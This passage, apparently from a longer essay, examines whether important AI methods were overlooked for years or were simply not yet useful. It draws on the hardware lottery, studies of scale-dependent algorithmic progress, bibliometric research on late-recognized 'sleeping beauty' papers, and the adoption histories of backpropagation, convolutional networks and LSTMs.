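The main objection is that heavy spending on AI does not mean heavy spending on every promising method. Alexander says that frontier labs "won't risk" pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. Yudkowsky made a more general version of this argument in 2021, writing that many advances happen where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The world spent a great deal on transport before the Wright brothers flew, but very little of it on machines like theirs. Companies were investing billions in better software before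 AlphaGo, yet no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was building a similar system. Similarly, a lab might spend $1 billion on the right method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even in an industry worth trillions.

A critic in the later discussion pointed out that Christiano's prediction depends on how one defines a field. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if it included balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight alone was not. Christiano replied that an obscure technology does sometimes overtake the best existing one at a task people care about, but that such cases account for a minority of progress. The 14% figure from AI Impacts is consistent with this, though a minority of that size is large enough to matter when a single case could be decisive.

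Labs crowd into the same paradigm because unproven ones are risky, but a public demonstration that a new method beats the alternatives removes much of that risk. A lab that kept ignoring the method would leave it to its rivals, including the developers of open-weight models, who have experience catching up. Smaller companies also have less reason to follow the crowd. OpenAI, for example, bet on size before its richer competitors did. So labs could neglect a method for years before its demonstration and still adopt it within months afterward.

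Alexander says the labs would produce the demonstration themselves when progress stalled, but they can only test proposals that someone has already developed far enough to try. They would also have to test them at a large enough scale, because the advantage of a method like the Transformer grows with training compute. A lab that compared a dozen shelved ideas in small runs could rank the best one too low. The labs could repeat the test at a larger scale with the computers they now own, provided they hadn't already dropped that idea.

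## The case that neglected methods were not yet useful

Christiano expects competition to keep researchers alert, while Byrnes expects them to ignore methods that have not yet produced results. A third view is that attention explains less of the delay than either of them supposes, because many neglected methods would have been of little use with the computers and data of their day. Researchers were slow to build what those methods needed, but they recognized the methods' value soon after they had built it.

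### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) gave the wider argument its name in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software people already have, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example of a losing idea is deep neural networks, which have many layers. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep networks by 1989, but the field did not widely accept these networks until the 2010s.

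Hooker blames much of the wait on computers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, can carry out almost any set of instructions, but its data must pass through a single channel to and from memory. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which soon fills that channel. Graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers designed for games and films, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

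Some researchers had already argued in essays from the early 1980s that neural networks would need hardware that could do many computations in parallel, and several groups built specialized machines over the next two decades. Most of the machines that worked were suited to the logic-based AI of the time. A few neural-network chips were promising, but there was no consumer market to pay for improved versions.

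Hardware can still hold back new methods. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and says the investment pays off only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for methods that already have customers. A new method may need its own chip to show good results, but few people will pay for that chip before they see the results. Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images that appeared in 2017, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the chips that companies have tuned for ordinary networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in repeated steps, may be another case.

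*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware design, for example by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet on sale. That was hard for a small field in the 1980s and is easier for a company like Google, which makes its own AI chips. A more basic difficulty, which Hooker concedes, is that nobody can rerun history with different chips to see whether an idea would have succeeded. Hooker also cites work from 2004 and 2006 that ran neural networks on GPUs, well before the 2012 image-recognition contest changed most researchers' minds. Those GPUs may have been too slow, or the datasets too small, but the lack of a suitable kind of chip can't explain that part of the delay.

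Better computers can also help people find methods. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in the same time. A method could therefore look neglected when in fact its supporters lacked the computing power to find the version that worked.

### How much of the progress needed scale

Hooker could not measure how far a method's value depends on computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which implies a doubling every eight months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of that estimate, valued the Transformer at almost two years of progress, or about an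 eightfold gain at that rate.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had improved efficiency only a little. One step in the network keeps its numbers in a stable range. Moving that step earlier improved efficiency by 87%, but simplifying it added only 9%. A better way of representing word order improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer schedule for adjusting the weights by less than 5%.

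Even these figures overstated the combined gain when multiplied together. When the team reversed four changes at once, the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, against a predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a 290-fold gap.

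The team then looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and fitted a scaling law, L = L₀ + a/Cᵇ, to each. The exponent b was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the gap between a Transformer's loss and the floor, L₀, and about 14% of an LSTM's. This small difference compounds as compute grows. If an LSTM uses compute C, a Transformer reaches the same loss with an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute, therefore grows as C^0.28 and almost doubles each time C rises tenfold.

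The other large gain came from a change in how developers divide their compute between a bigger model and more text. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, which replaced it in 2022, the developer would make the model about 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. The two rules give almost the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget for 2023.

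Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the version of their paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and a 3,360-fold gain in a later revision. The later figure combines gains of roughly 352-fold from the switch to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Because these gains multiply, the team calculates their shares from logarithms. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and together with the Chinchilla rule, the other scale-dependent change, for 88%. The combined share was close to 90% in the conference version too. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which the team suggests could be due to better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations.

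The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on the trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain in every case, so the claim that a few such changes dominated is better supported than any of the totals.

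Gundlach and colleagues may even have missed a scale-dependent advance. They assumed that mixture-of-experts designs bring a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found the gain grows with compute. The two studies disagree about its size, with one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

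### What one small test can miss

An invented example shows how a researcher could test an important method carefully and still set it aside. Suppose a new method's gain over the old one is

G = (C/C₀)^0.3, with C₀ = 10¹⁷ FLOP,

where C is the compute that the old method uses and C/G is what the new one needs for the same result. A rival method has a fixed gain of 2.

| Compute used by the old method | Gain from the scale-dependent method | Gain from the fixed method |
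|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1 | 2 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 | 2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 63 | 2 |

Someone who tests both methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP will find that each halves the compute required, and will have no reason to prefer the one whose advantage grows with scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP that method needs twice as much compute as the old one, so it looks like a mistake. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they take about seven years to go from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Over that time the method's compute savings would grow from minor to enormous, even though nobody had misread a result.

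Tests at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would distinguish the two methods, since one gain doubles at each step and the other stays constant. The two smaller tests would add only 11% to the compute used by the largest. The forecast would be imprecise, though. If the gains measured in the smallest and largest tests were each wrong by a factor of 1.2, in opposite directions, the predicted gain at 10²³ FLOP could be as low as about 21 or as high as about 190. Even the lower figure would justify a bigger test, provided the trend holds.

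Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, told an interviewer that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A lab that has seen this happen several times has good reason to distrust the next promising small result, even one that would have held up at large scale.

The Chinchilla rule is the best real example of a gain that was hard to see early. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes offers two reasons why the correction took until 2022: it made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding the error required a series of very large and expensive runs. Training models to reason at length may be another example. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model already achieves occasionally, so Epoch AI thinks it would probably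 have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

The Transformer fits this argument less well, although it supplies most of the measured gain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, it was already about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM. At the compute researchers used in 2017, it was about 91 times as efficient, according to an estimate Forethought gives from an earlier version of the study. Researchers would have needed only a modest test to find this advantage. A method can therefore be worth adopting when it first appears, even if most of its eventual value comes from scale.

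Forethought concludes from this that as compute grows, a method that works better at scale becomes harder to miss and takes less skill to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a well-built one might beat an LSTM by 1,000-fold and a badly built one by 100-fold, and researchers would notice either. But someone would have to try the method at a large scale, and only a few companies can afford to.

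### Gains that were available at once

Some improvements needed no new hardware. In 2022 an engineer rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, then added techniques developed since. The changes cut the number of misread test digits from 82 to 32 out of 2,007. The largest single improvement came from adding copies of the training images shifted by a pixel, which researchers could have done in 1989. Together, the changes made training take almost four times as long, or about 12 days instead of 3 on the original workstation, which would still have been practical.

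The same experiment also supports the view that some neglected methods were not yet useful. Several well-known later inventions help only in much larger networks, and a miniature Transformer for images did worse than the 1989 design. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for language suggest something similar. The LSTM and Transformer curves cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, the bottom of the range tested, and the LSTM does better below that. The 1989 network used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in its three days of training, so the same workstation would have needed more than a year to reach the crossing point.

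Better data is a larger example of an immediate gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the gain from data came from better filtering of web pages, and it showed up in small models, so a lack of computing power does little to explain any delay in finding it. The comparison is weaker evidence against Gundlach and colleagues than it appears. It begins after the switch to the Transformer, and Patel and Han say their runs were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

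A further objection is that a method's measured usefulness depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. Anyone who defends past neglect by saying that a method offered little benefit therefore has to specify the method it is compared with and the amount of compute.

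The comparison may also be unfair to whichever method is out of fashion. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years working out the best settings for Transformers. LSTMs might do better with the same effort. A new method has the same disadvantage when researchers compare it with one that thousands of people have already tuned. Its results can be poor because it was neglected, so they are weak evidence that researchers were right to neglect it.

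### Where the three views part

Byrnes takes these results as modest evidence for an idea he associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best that any one approach can do. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. But his conclusion is the opposite of Christiano's: a new approach could go from its first working version to nearly full strength very fast.

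Scale dependence fits Byrnes's argument less well. If the next method's advantage also grows with compute, a group with ten chips would see only a small part of it, and a rich lab would see the rest first. Byrnes replies that the method he expects will need very little compute. Two large changes are too few to show whether the next one will depend on scale. A commenter on *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implied this by asking what would happen after a third.

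The three views give different answers to four questions that evidence can address.

| Question | Overlooked for years | Noticed within months | Not yet useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does important work sleep? | Often, when its supporters lack money or results | Rarely in a large, well-funded field | Often, until the right hardware or data arrives |
| Did AI's long delays come after a demonstration? | Mostly before, because nobody paid for one | No, because rivals copy a proven success | Mostly before, because nobody could have given one sooner |
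| Has attention quickened? | Toward language models, but not toward their rivals | Yes, because far more money is at stake | Perhaps, but faster growth in compute would also shorten delays |
| Would an advance show in measurements? | Not until the method is nearly finished | Yes, as a weaker version that is catching up | Yes, in large tests or in tests at several scales |

The dates of past demonstrations are the most useful evidence, because all three views imply that researchers respond fairly quickly to a clear success. If the field ignored a method for years after it had beaten its rivals on hardware that people already owned, neither competition nor poor hardware could explain the delay. Much less of the delay could be due to inattention if neglected methods were usually adopted soon after a new chip or dataset appeared.

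## What research on delayed recognition has found

Researchers who study science have counted neglected papers for decades, and their work is the best evidence of how often important research goes unrecognized for years. It is weaker evidence of how fast a field reacts to a demonstration, because they measure the delay from publication, which is usually when the idea was proposed rather than when it was shown to work.

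### Discoveries ahead of their time

Early research dealt with individual cases. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), sociologists in the 1960s described scientists who resisted new ideas because the ideas clashed with accepted science or came from people of low standing. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered a different explanation in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to what scientists already accept.

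His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that genes consist of DNA. Geneticists discussed the result widely but could not build on it. Most thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, which would have left it unable to carry information. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention. By then a chemist had shown that the proportions of the four units vary from one organism to another. When a second experiment pointed to DNA in 1952, geneticists accepted the conclusion at once, and within months they were speculating about a genetic code.

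Researchers took eight years to respond to Avery's result, which counts against the idea that they respond quickly to a clear success. But Avery had explained what genes are made of without giving geneticists a better method than the ones they had, so a geneticist who ignored the result did not fall behind a rival who used it.

Stent also thought that scientists could be right to ignore premature claims. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later UC Press book about his article, discusses this point. In his day some psychologists reported that they could transfer a memory by injecting an untrained animal with an extract from a trained one. Few brain researchers checked, because nothing they knew about the brain could explain such a result, and those who tried the experiments found them hard to repeat. The chemist Michael Polanyi accepted that scientists should treat such claims this way,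 even though it had hurt him. Other scientists rejected his theory of how gases stick to solids, published between 1914 and 1916, and rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi wrote that the mistake was unavoidable, because scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong.

Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (1990), he searched the index's 750 most-cited papers for any that had ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 qualified. One was Thomas Anderson's paper on a way to prepare specimens for electron microscopes. Anderson recalled that everyone knew about the method from pictures he showed at meetings, but that it became popular only when scanning electron microscopes became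 practical, almost two decades later. Another was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on how the body responds to adrenaline. One journal rejected it, and Ahlquist blamed the delay in its recognition on ideas that had been accepted since 1890.

Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition was slow to gain attention. Mir and Ausloos found that other researchers cited it only ten times in its first 25 years.

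### How rare are sleeping beauties?

Interest grew after van Raan's *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) gave papers with delayed recognition a more memorable name and three measures. The length of sleep is the number of years in which a paper draws few citations. The depth of sleep is its average citations per year during that time, and an average of one or fewer counts as deep sleep. The awake intensity is its citations per year over the next four years.

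Van Raan applied these measures to about 20 million papers. Of roughly a million published in 1988, 41 slept deeply for ten years and then collected 21 to 30 citations in the next four. Looser definitions gave between 100 and 1,000 sleepers a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all papers. He also fitted a formula,

N ∝ s⁻²·⁷ × c²·⁵ × w⁻⁶·⁶,

where N is the number of sleepers, s is the length of sleep, c is the number of citations during it and w is the awake intensity. Doubling the length of sleep cuts the number of papers to about 15%, and doubling the awake intensity cuts it to about 1%. Papers that sleep for a long time and then become very highly cited are therefore extremely rare.

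The most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans, which no other researcher cited for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently found the same phenomenon. A colleague then remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

Other counts also found few sleepers. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, examined 450,000 papers from 1980 and found 60 that scientists first neglected and then cited heavily, or 1.3 in every 10,000. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, found 126 typical sleepers among 166,870 natural-science papers from 1980, almost six times that rate. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined a sleeper. Ye and Bornmann note that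 in an earlier study of the 450,000 papers, the count ranged from 16 to 77 depending on how strictly the researchers defined neglect and later success.

### The beauty coefficient

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, tried to avoid arbitrary thresholds. They calculated a beauty coefficient, B, for 22.4 million papers that had at least one citation. Let cₜ be a paper's citations in year t after publication, and let m be the year in which its yearly citations peak. Draw a straight line from its citations in year 0 to its peak. In year t, the height of that line is

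ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m.

The beauty coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of the line each year, divided by that year's citations:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m.

Dividing each year's shortfall by that year's citations makes the shortfall count for less when people already cite the paper. The divisor is always at least 1, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a paper has no citations for four years and then gets ten.

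| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total, B, is 15. Ke and colleagues define the awakening as the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line, which here is year 3, just before the jump. A paper whose citations grow steadily, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, stays on the line and has a B of 0. If the first paper had received two citations in each of years 1, 2 and 3, its B would fall from 15 to 4.5.

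B varied continuously across all 22.4 million papers, with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. The top 1,000 papers had a B of about 318 or more. The highest, 11,600, belonged to a 1906 chemistry paper that awoke in 2002. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) says that this study raised van Raan's estimate at least a hundredfold. But any percentage of sleepers depends on the chosen cut-off.

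Ke and colleagues then checked whether chance could produce such long sleeps. They randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total the same and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B in the reshuffled data was 30, while one real physics paper had a B of 1,722. They also tried a model in which papers attract new citations in proportion to the number they already have. It too produced a much narrower range of B than the real data, so something other than luck or early popularity must explain the long sleepers.

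B combines how long a paper was neglected with how high its citations later peaked, which is a drawback in a fast-growing field. If a paper has no citations until it peaks at c citations in year m, then B = c(m − 1)/2. B is therefore 1,000 for a paper that peaks at 20 citations after 101 years, and also for one that peaks at 1,000 citations after three years. A high B for a popular AI paper could reflect a brief delay followed by a great deal of interest.

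### What wakes a paper

Many neglected papers gain recognition when researchers in another discipline find a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the most delayed recognition, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, a 1977 study of a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network researchers began using its data to test their methods. If AI follows this pattern, the decisive idea might already exist in statistics or neuroscience, where people who read only AI papers would not see it.

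Other papers are recognized late because researchers lack the tools to follow them up. In 1935 Albert Einstein and two colleagues questioned whether quantum mechanics gave a complete description of reality. According to Works in Progress, the paper caused intense debate and a newspaper headline, but physicists could not test the issue conclusively until lasers improved in the early 1980s. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 1994. Sometimes even the discoverer sees no use for a finding. Osamu Shimomura, who reported a glowing jellyfish protein in 1962, later admitted that he had known of no application for it. Three decades later, biologists learned to make other organisms produce the protein, and it became a standard way to watch processes inside living cells.

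These cases support the view that neglected work was often not yet useful, but they are famous examples, and nobody has sorted a random sample of sleepers by cause. Once the missing tool arrived or the new use became possible, someone also had to notice, and citation records don't show how much of each delay came after that point.

### Computer science and engineering

The closest evidence to AI is van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). He looked for papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. In engineering and computer science, 367 of 1,155,532 little-cited papers fit this pattern, or about 1 in 3,150. The rate was about 1 in 2,660 in physics and 1 in 4,410 in chemistry, so engineering and computer science were not unusual. The latest of these papers dates from 1994. The database also covers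 mainly journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences.

MIT had the most sleepers in physics, and IBM had the most of any company in engineering and computer science. Sleepers did not come mainly from obscure institutions, and papers from prestigious ones can still be overlooked. MIT and IBM also publish a great deal, so the figures don't show that their papers were especially likely to become sleepers. More than half of the physics sleepers were in applied fields, which contradicts the idea that neglected papers are mostly abstract theory.

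Van Raan found that the number of sleepers rose between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, even after he allowed for the growth in publishing. More recently, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) found that the share of medical papers that slept for five years stopped rising in the late 1990s. Longer sleeps also became less common relative to shorter ones. Papers from 1980 to 1984 included 75 ten-year sleepers and 291 five-year sleepers, a ratio of about one to four. Papers from 1998 to 2002 included 194 ten-year sleepers and 1,568 five-year sleepers, or about one to eight. This is modest evidence that science has become quicker to rediscover neglected work.

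### Patents as an early sign

Inventors sometimes use a paper before scientists take much notice of it. Van Raan and Winnink studied medical papers that were rarely cited for five years and then cited often, and found that 12.6% of them were cited in patents. Among those cited in patents, about a quarter of the papers from the 1980s were first cited in a patent while scientists still rarely cited them. For papers from the 2000s, the share was 70% to 80%.

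In *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge*, Du, Li and colleagues (2019) compared 200 papers that scientists recognized late with 200 that won attention at once and then faded. All had appeared in *Science* or *Nature* and had at least 200 citations. Patents cited 99 of the late papers, and 69 of these were first cited in a patent before scientists recognized them.

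Patent citations are an unreliable and late warning sign, though. Half of the late papers had none, while 35% of the instant successes had at least one. For the late papers that patents did cite, the median wait for the first patent citation was 14 years. Some of these citations come from patent examiners, who add earlier work that the inventors may never have read. An examiner added the first patent citation to John Maynard Smith's 1970 paper on how proteins evolve.

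By a rough calculation, a patent citation would be of little help to someone searching for sleepers. Du and colleagues report that patents cite 29% of van Raan's sleepers in engineering and computer science, compared with 4.4% of scientific papers in general. If the 4.4% also holds for papers that never wake, a patent citation raises the odds that a neglected paper will wake by a factor of 6.7, from about 1 in 3,150 to about 1 in 470. Patents may cite a smaller share of the papers that never wake, and if that share were 1%, the odds would improve to about 1 in 110. Both estimates are too favorable, because the 29% includes citations from patents filed after the sleepers woke.

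### Two different probabilities

Most of these studies measure how common sleepers are among all papers, or among ignored ones, so their low rates don't show that a decisive advance is unlikely to be neglected. The more relevant figure is the share of important papers that were sleepers.

| | Cited early | Ignored for ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unimportant | 39,930 | 59,970 | 99,900 |
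| Total | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

In this invented field, an ignored paper has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being important, but researchers ignored 30% of the important papers for ten years. The 30% figure is the relevant one for judging whether researchers would miss a decisive advance. The 1 in 2,000 figure would help someone decide whether to read a particular ignored paper.

Garfield's count is the closest estimate of how often important papers are neglected at first. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers were, or a little under 3%. He could have missed some, because a paper recognized late had less time to collect the more than 1,300 citations it needed to make the list. On the other hand, his definition of neglect was broad enough to include a paper with ten citations a year, which is hardly unknown. Few of the 750 mattered as much to their fields as a decisive advance would to AI.

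All of these studies also leave out important papers that nobody has recognized yet. Glänzel and Garfield judge significance by citations, so they don't count a valuable paper that everyone still ignores. Suppose 50 of the "unimportant" ignored papers in the table are actually important. The true share of important papers that slept would then be 80 out of 150, or 53%, rather than the 30% calculated from citations.

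Experts doubt that many such papers exist. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Cressey (2015), in *'Sleeping beauty' papers slumber for decades*, that a paper with no citations after ten years will probably never get any. They are surely right about the typical paper. But a paper could also remain uncited because nobody looked at it, so a lack of later citations is weak evidence that it had no value.

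At an hour per paper, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to read 3,150 neglected papers and could expect to find one future sleeper, which might go on to earn only five citations a year. Works in Progress suggested in 2023 that AI could search the literature for forgotten results, which would make the reading much faster. But someone would still have to test whether a neglected AI method works, and if the improvement depends on scale, the test might have to be large and expensive.

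### What citation counts leave out

Nobody can yet count today's sleepers. Van Raan's definition for computer science requires ten years of sleep and ten years awake, so with citation data through 2025, he could classify papers only up to 2006. Requiring five years of each would extend the limit to 2016, the year before the Transformer paper appeared. In citation data, an important AI paper published after 2016 and still asleep looks the same as an unimportant one.

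Citations are also a poor measure of use. According to Works in Progress, scientists in many fields used principal component analysis, a way of summarizing many variables with a few, long before Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on it awoke in 2002. The same is true of Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical test, and of the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to solve hard calculations. People often learn such methods from textbooks or colleagues and never cite the original paper. Some sleepers with a very high B were therefore not neglected.

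Unpublished work can also make a delay look like instant recognition. If a frontier lab keeps a method secret, and another team discovers it five years later and publishes it to immediate acclaim, the citation record will show no delay, even though most of the field went without the method in the meantime.

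## How long important AI methods waited to be adopted

Citation records rarely show when researchers began to use a method, but for some important AI methods, theses, contest results, interviews and product launches do. In most of these cases, the long wait came before anyone had shown that the method worked. Once someone had, adoption took a few years at most.

The dates below are whole years, so a lag of "one year" could mean anything from a few weeks to almost two years. The adoption dates are the least certain because they are judgments about when most people working on the relevant kind of problem had started using the method. They could easily be wrong by a year or two.

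### Backpropagation

Backpropagation finds the right direction of change for every weight in a network in one backward pass. The alternative of nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network takes 18,630 runs for a network with 18,629 weights. By one way of counting in Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs, however many weights there are.

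People in several fields separately discovered reverse-mode automatic differentiation. Gerardi Ostrowski used it in the 1960s to model chemical processes, and others used it to design circuits. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors. He wrote his thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and never promoted the method as a way to adjust many quantities at once with little computation. According to Griewank, it drew little response until the late 1980s.

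Early neural-network researchers badly wanted a method like backpropagation, but their neurons were either on or off, and backpropagation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the people involved, Paul Werbos worked out the method around 1971 and offered to write it up for a course at Harvard. His committee doubted it would work and told him to prove some theorems first. He did not manage to publish it until about 1982. Larry Ho, one of the doubters, was later among those credited with inventing backpropagation.

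The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 and showed it to Geoffrey Hinton, who told him it wouldn't work because it would get stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Hinton spent over a year on a rival method of his own before he gave up on it and returned to backpropagation. None of his ten students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend. He almost rejected it again because the weights in his first test didn't look as he expected, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

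In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the demonstration that made backpropagation popular. Most neural-network researchers were using it by about 1988, two years after the demonstration and 18 years after the idea. Poor hardware may explain some of the delay in the early 1970s, when computer time was scarce, but it explains little of the delay after 1982, since Hinton needed only a weekend to write a working program.

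### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect the same patterns wherever they appear, and later layers combine simple patterns into complicated ones. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this kind in 1979. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. By 1996 commercial check-reading machines were using the technology, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, and at one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of the checks deposited in the United States.

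Before 2012, most computer-vision researchers preferred other methods because convolutional networks did badly on larger and more complex images. AlexNet changed their minds that year. It differed little in design from LeCun's earlier networks, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in one he described in 1998. It also needed far more labeled images. When Fei-Fei Li began to build ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, she calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to label it. Hiring workers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks reduced that to two years.

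The winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, used an older method and barely improved on earlier work. In 2012, the five best guesses of AlexNet, a convolutional network, included the right label for 85% of the images, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner's had. Understanding AI reports that LeCun stood up after the presentation and called the result proof. By the 2013 contest, most entrants were using convolutional networks.

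The recognition lag is one year if counted from AlexNet, but 17 years if counted from the check-reading machines. The shorter figure is fairer for computer vision as a whole, because success with ten digits did not show that the method would work on photographs. Still, inattention may account for up to three years of the wait for AlexNet, since ImageNet was ready in 2009 and suitable chips were already on sale. ImageNet might also have come sooner if more people had thought it worth building; a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far".

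### LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Training passes an error signal back through every step. If each step shrinks the signal by 10%, less than 0.003% remains after 100 steps, and the network can't learn from anything that far back. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in a 1991 thesis. The LSTM, which he developed with his supervisor Jürgen Schmidhuber, keeps information in a memory cell that passes the signal back without shrinking it, and uses gates to control what enters and leaves the cell.

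Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described the LSTM in a 1995 technical report that failed peer review, and a journal published it in 1997. The version that most people later used, with a gate for forgetting, dates from 1999–2000, and an important method for training LSTMs on speech and handwriting dates from 2006. In 2009 LSTMs won three handwriting recognition contests, in French, Farsi and Arabic. Google used them in its speech recognition in 2015 and in its translation service by 2016–17 (Schmidhuber, 2019, *Deep Learning*).

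If we count 2009 as the demonstration of LSTMs and 2015 as their adoption, recognition took six years, and adoption came 20 years after the idea. Schmidhuber has every reason to complain of neglect, so he is more believable when he says that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper before LSTMs could translate well. Speech companies were also paying attention to neural networks after 2009. Hinton's group got surprisingly good results that year with a different design, which the companies adopted first.

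### Mixture of experts

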